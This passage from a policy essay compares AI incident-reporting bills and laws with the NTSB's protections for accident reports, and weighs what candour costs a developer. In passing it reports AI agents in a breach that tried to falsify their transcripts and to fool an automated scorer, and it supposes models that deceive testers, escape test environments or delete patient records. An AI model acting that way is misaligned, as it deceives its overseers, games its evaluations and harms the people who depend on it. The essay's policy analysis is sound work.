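Most of the bills in Congress are about getting incidents reported. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on June 25, before the Hugging Face breach. Under the bill, developers would send the government an initial report and add to it as they learned more. According to a press release from Moran's office, the bill protects sensitive, classified and security-relevant information but allows agencies to share reports with the intelligence community and law enforcement. Those terms would do little to reassure a company worried about prosecution, and the release's description of the protections does not address damages suits.

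After the breach, Moran and Ted Lieu proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models the government considers too dangerous. It would also require incident reports, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Unlike an airline talking to the NTSB, a developer reporting under this bill would give evidence to a department that could shut down its product.

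The FRONTIER Act instead requires independent verification of AI companies. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) notes that OpenAI has backed that provision. Singh objects to saying the agents went "rogue" because this obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. His objection fits awkwardly with a no-blame investigation, although the NTSB also examines a company's training, equipment and management when it looks for a cause.

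In November, a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed a cyber and AI review board, which is closer to an accident board. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported that their bill would also set safeguards for federal AI agents and improve coordination between technology providers and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The title doesn't show how much the board would resemble the NTSB, which would depend on whether it could issue subpoenas, who could remove its members, and what courts could do with its reports.

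The Cyber Safety Review Board shows why those details matter. President Biden's 2021 executive order on cybersecurity created the board, which its supporters compared to the NTSB. It had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate. In a 2024 report on a breach at Microsoft, the board called the intrusion preventable and the company's security culture inadequate, and no law equivalent to section 1154(b) barred the use of those conclusions in damages suits. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

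Congress can also investigate itself the causes of AI incidents. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) urged the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. In December, Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats were planning to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. A congressional committee has subpoena power, but its members often want to establish fault, and section 1154(b) would not cover its report.

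None of these proposals clearly includes a statement privilege, but Congress has already enacted something similar for cyberattacks. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, the required reports, and any records a company creates solely to prepare them, cannot be used as evidence or obtained in discovery. The company's other records remain available. A similar clause for AI would protect a developer's own account of an incident, but plaintiffs could still obtain the server logs. Section 1154(b) doesn't protect an airline's own account this way.

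### What existing laws require

Some AI companies already have a legal duty to report incidents. But Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. This is partly because the laws set high thresholds and leave most of the investigating to the companies.

| Law | What companies must report | Independent investigation | Use of the report in a damages suit |
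|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days | Not required | No bar, though the public cannot request the report from the state |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Not required | No bar |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, normally within 15 days | Not required; the provider investigates | No bar, though authorities must keep confidential information secret |

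California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not require a report under SB 53, according to GovAI. Most of the law's reporting categories require death, bodily injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The nearest fit might be the category for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, since some of the agents tried to falsify their transcripts. But that category applies only if the behavior shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Kara would extend reporting to near misses and to models that a company is still training, testing or using internally, which would cover a case like this one.

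The definition of an incident is unsettled outside California too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on it as of July 2025, and counted near misses as well as events that caused harm. Its comparison of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as a basic design question. California and New York both send incident reports to state government, but neither has set up an equivalent of the NTSB to investigate the incidents.

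SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a journalist or competitor cannot use that law to get a copy from the state. The exemption does not make the reports privileged, so someone suing the developer could still request the company's own copy in discovery, and a judge would apply the ordinary rules of evidence. The White House began its own reporting process in October 2026, but the executive branch cannot bar reports from civil trials on its own. That would take a statute or a change to the rules of evidence.

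European law comes closer to the NTSB on preserving evidence. Article 73 requires a provider to investigate a serious incident and to inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

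The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026, also makes it easier for injured people to get evidence from companies. It treats software as a product and lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has shown a plausible case. That evidence could include a developer's incident reports.

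## Would a report bar make AI developers more candid?

Copying the NTSB's report bar would address only some of the reasons companies withhold facts from investigators. The argument for the bar is that companies should speak more freely if no court can use the official report against them. But the same facts can reach a court in other ways, and companies have reasons besides damages to fear an investigation.

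### What candor costs

In a hypothetical case with made-up numbers, an AI agent deletes a hospital network's patient records, and the network sues the developer for $100 million. The developer's engineers had seen similar behavior in tests two months earlier. If the company keeps quiet about the tests, the network has a 20% chance of winning. If the company tells the investigators, and they include the tests in their report, the chance rises to 60%.

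The expected cost of candor is (q1 − q0) × L, where L is the possible loss, q0 is the hospitals' chance of winning if the company stays silent, and q1 is their chance if it speaks. Here that is 0.4 × $100 million, or $40 million.

Now suppose Congress bars the report from court. The hospitals can't use the official conclusion, but they can still get the test records and the engineers' testimony. If the bar lowers their chance of winning to 55%, candor still costs the developer $35 million. A statement privilege would help the developer more, especially if the investigators also kept its statement confidential, because the hospitals' lawyers might never think to ask about the tests. They could still find the records in discovery, so suppose the hospitals' chance of winning is 30%.

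| Legal protection | Hospitals' chance of winning if the developer speaks | Expected cost of candor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $40 million |
| Report bar | 55% | $35 million |
| Statement privilege, with confidentiality | 30% | $10 million |

The bar would save the developer more if the hospitals had the facts but needed the investigators' analysis to explain them than if they had a good expert of their own.

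Strong discovery also reduces how much a company loses by being candid. If the lawyers had a 75% chance of finding the test records without the company's help, the hospitals would have a 50% chance of winning even if the company stayed silent. Speaking would then cost the company only $10 million, even with no legal protection. A duty to keep good records could therefore encourage candor as much as a privilege would, without taking evidence away from the hospitals.

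Penalties for concealment can also encourage candor, by making silence more expensive. If a developer that stayed silent had a 25% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $160 million to outweigh the $40 million cost of candor. With a report bar, it would still have to exceed $140 million. California's SB 53 caps its civil penalties at $1 million per violation.

### What aviation shows

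No study appears to have isolated the bar's effect on candor, and doing so would be difficult. The same 1934 act introduced the bar, subpoena power and mandatory publication, so investigators have never had those powers without the bar.

However, the same company has behaved very differently under the same rule. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) describes two cases involving Boeing. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing all 230 people aboard, investigators wanted to know whether nearby air conditioning equipment could have created flammable vapor in the center fuel tank. Boeing said it had no studies on the question, but it did have one. Getting it released took three years, the involvement of a Senate subcommittee chairman and a freedom of information request. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial and military divisions.

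But when Boeing's tests showed that the 737's rudder could jam, the company took the results to the NTSB. The redesign and retrofit cost well over $100 million. The report bar can't explain why Boeing volunteered one damaging finding and failed to produce another. If Boeing's explanation for the missing study is true, stronger legal protection wouldn't have helped, because the people answering the NTSB's questions didn't know about the study.

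People who knew the system disagreed about how candid parties typically were. Norman Mineta, who had chaired the House aviation subcommittee, told Salon that he could not recall any party withholding information. Douglas Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator, said he had encountered deliberate delays and misleading statements "all the time".

The party system gives companies reasons to cooperate that have little to do with the bar. A manufacturer that joins an investigation sees the evidence early. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, it also checks the factual reports for accuracy and can propose its own findings, but takes no part in the Board's analysis. Under the NTSB's rules, a party must share the findings of any internal review prompted by the accident, and it can lose its place in the investigation for withholding information. Mineta argued that the other parties also keep it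 honest, since an airline, an engine maker and a pilots' union each want to shift the blame away from themselves. The NTSB can also issue subpoenas, though Salon reported that it rarely did.

Joining an NTSB investigation as a party even means giving up some protection in court. Party representatives must sign a form agreeing that they and their employers will not claim privilege in civil suits over information they received through the investigation. Companies evidently think taking part is worth giving up that protection.

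In the late 1990s the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, asked the RAND Corporation to examine the arrangement. RAND's report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that it works well under most circumstances, but that the parties' conflicts of interest may jeopardize an investigation's integrity or appear to. The conflict comes largely from litigation, because the companies that help establish the facts are often the ones that families will sue. Kahl (2001), in *The Book Shelf*, a review for an air disaster advocacy group, wrote that parties are therefore not always forthcoming, so investigators have to know the right question to ask. The bar had then been in place for about 65 years and had not removed the pressure that litigation puts on the parties.

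Lebow wanted to keep the party system but repair it. She told Salon that the NTSB should reduce its dependence on industry by drawing more on the Air Force, NASA and universities. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) described similar concerns years later, including companies lobbying NTSB officials over the wording of findings. Such lobbying suggests that findings can still harm companies despite the bar, and companies may worry about how regulators, customers and opposing lawyers will read them.

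### Protecting the person who speaks

The clearest examples of witnesses refusing to talk involve criminal law, which the bar does not cover. After a pipeline rupture in Bellingham, Washington, in 1999, witnesses refused to cooperate with the NTSB because they feared incriminating themselves. The case came up repeatedly in the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *The Trend Toward Criminalizing Aviation Accidents* (2000), the record of a hearing on prosecutions after accidents. Kenneth Quinn, who represented SabreTech, a maintenance company charged over the 1996 ValuJet crash, testified that it had become "borderline malpractice" for a lawyer not to tell a client at risk of prosecution about the right to stay silent.

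Quinn and other industry witnesses asked Congress to keep statements to investigators out of criminal trials. Quinn was willing to leave compensation to the civil courts. This suggests that, after 66 years with a report bar, protection from damages suits was not what companies most lacked, though they may still have feared such suits. JD Supra's *Preparing for NTSB Investigative Interviews* warns former military pilots that lawyers and prosecutors may use what a witness tells the NTSB, whereas military safety interviews are privileged.

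At the same hearing, Paul McCarthy of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, described a narrower protection that he said had worked since 1990. If an FAA official sits in on a pilot's NTSB interview, the FAA will not use the pilot's answers in a later case against the pilot's certificate. The union gives surviving pilots a lawyer and about a day to recover, then lets the NTSB interview them fully. This is only the union's account, but it connects a specific protection to pilots' decision to talk, which nobody seems to have done for the report bar.

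NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) also protects the person who speaks. Since 1976, it has taken confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. NASA cannot punish them, and it removes identifying details before sharing their reports. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement. If it learns of an inadvertent violation some other way, it will generally waive the fine or suspension for someone who reported it within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. It can still record the violation.

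The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives tens of thousands of reports a year, which shows that people will report their own mistakes when they are offered confidentiality and immunity. Neither protection applies to accidents or crimes. Most near misses also injure nobody, so there is usually nobody with grounds to sue for damages. ASRS is therefore good evidence for protecting people who report near misses, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of keeping accident reports out of court.

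An AI version of NASA's aviation safety reporting system could protect individual engineers, who may fear losing their jobs more than they fear a judgment against their employer. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. Many airlines fly the same aircraft, so NASA can describe a near miss without revealing who was involved. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a detailed account of how a model escaped a test environment might identify the developer even without naming it.

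### Where AI differs

An airline can't hide a crash, so it only has to decide how much to say about the cause. An AI developer may be able to decide whether anyone learns of an incident. Hugging Face noticed a break-in to its systems, but if a model deceives its testers inside a company, there may be no outside victim to report it.

Candor costs a developer more when the harm would otherwise go untraced. If the agent in the hospital example had corrupted the records so subtly that the hospitals would never trace the damage to the developer, they would have no chance of winning if the developer stayed silent. The cost of speaking would therefore rise by $20 million in every row of the table. With a report bar, it would be $55 million. Even with a statement privilege, it would be $30 million, because the hospitals would now know whom to sue. Legal protection encourages candor least in the hidden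 incidents that investigators most need to hear about, so a duty to report and a real chance of detection matter more.

The same distinction helps with a dispute about whether reporting adds to a company's legal risk. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, holds that it does, while The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, holds that it lowers the risk. Thierer's view fits incidents that nobody outside the company knows about, since a report may lead to a lawsuit. The Future Society's view fits incidents the public already knows about, where a prompt report may limit the damage and make it harder for a plaintiff to argue that the company covered them up.

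AI investigators can also collect less evidence themselves. A plane crash leaves wreckage, but the main record of an AI incident is usually the developer's logs, which the company may overwrite during routine maintenance, as OpenAI did with its agents' early messages. A report bar would not prevent this loss, so even a company willing to disclose its logs may no longer have them. The NTSB's rules require an aircraft operator to keep all its records, internal documents and memoranda about an accident until the Board releases it from the duty. A similar rule for AI would have to start earlier, since a developer may not recognize an incident until weeks after the first signs.

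Another of McCarthy's arguments against punishing honest mistakes was that a pilot who crashes usually dies, and so needs no other motive to fly carefully. AI developers do not share the danger in that way, so the prospect of paying damages may be an important reason for them to take care. Congress would therefore risk more by weakening that incentive than in aviation.

A report bar would not stop regulators from fining the developer or restricting its model. A company about to release a product might fear regulatory action more than a lawsuit years later. Congress could limit the use of a company's statements in penalty cases, as the FAA does for pilots' interviews. But it could hardly tell a regulator to ignore a dangerous model because the developer had disclosed the danger. A sensible compromise would be to waive some fines for prompt reporting while leaving the regulator free to order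 repairs.

### What injured people could lose

In the hospital example, a report bar saves the developer $5 million and reduces the hospitals' expected compensation by the same amount. In aviation, families can often make up for the missing report by hiring an engineer to examine the wreckage. Someone harmed by an AI system might need access to the model and its training records, costly computing power, and an expert to analyze the evidence. If only the developer and the government's investigators had that access, excluding the official analysis could end the case.

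The usual reply is to publish the facts and bar only the conclusions. An AI agency could release transcripts, test results and system settings in a factual report, and a court could give the victim's expert supervised access to the model. This would help, but facts and conclusions are harder to separate in an AI accident than in one caused by a broken fuel line. Wijk and colleagues had to interpret thousands of messages and actions to conclude that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. A victim's expert would need most of the same material to reach that conclusion independently, and the money to pay for the work.

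Victims also have to wait for much of the evidence until the NTSB finishes its investigation. Green and Pounian (2016), in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*, point out that this can take more than two years, while the deadline for filing a suit approaches. Both men represent plaintiffs, but their complaint is reasonable. The delay should be easier to fix for AI, because investigators can give victims a copy of a log and keep the original. A court could restrict who sees trade secrets or security flaws, and Congress could pause the filing deadline during an investigation.

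Families cannot join NTSB investigations as parties, but the companies they may sue can. Lebow defended this to Salon, saying that families have no technical expertise and that admitting their lawyers would start a rush to sign up clients. Victims of AI accidents sometimes do have technical expertise. Hugging Face had engineers and its own records of the attack, and an investigator would have wanted both. An AI agency could admit technically qualified victims and, like the NTSB, exclude everyone's lawyers.

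A report bar sometimes helps victims. Green and Pounian describe Georgina Joshi, a pilot who died with her four passengers near Bloomington, Indiana, in 2006. The NTSB blamed her for descending too low. Her father hired engineers, who concluded that she had swerved to avoid another plane and that air traffic controllers were at fault. He sued the FAA and obtained a settlement, but the NTSB refused to change its finding, and the D.C. Circuit held that he could not challenge it in court. The bar would at least have prevented a judge deciding his claim from considering the finding. An agency investigating AI accidents could also make mistakes, and a developer that had helped it establish the facts would want to show a jury a report that cleared its model.

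The hardest case is a developer that accepts the protection and still hides evidence. Congress could write an exception to the bar for companies that conceal or destroy records. But plaintiffs would then have a reason to allege concealment in every suit, and companies could not be sure in advance that the bar would apply. An honest mistake, such as the miscommunication Boeing described, could look like concealment three years later. Limiting the exception to knowing concealment would reduce that risk, but plaintiffs would then have to prove what the company knew, often from the company's own files.
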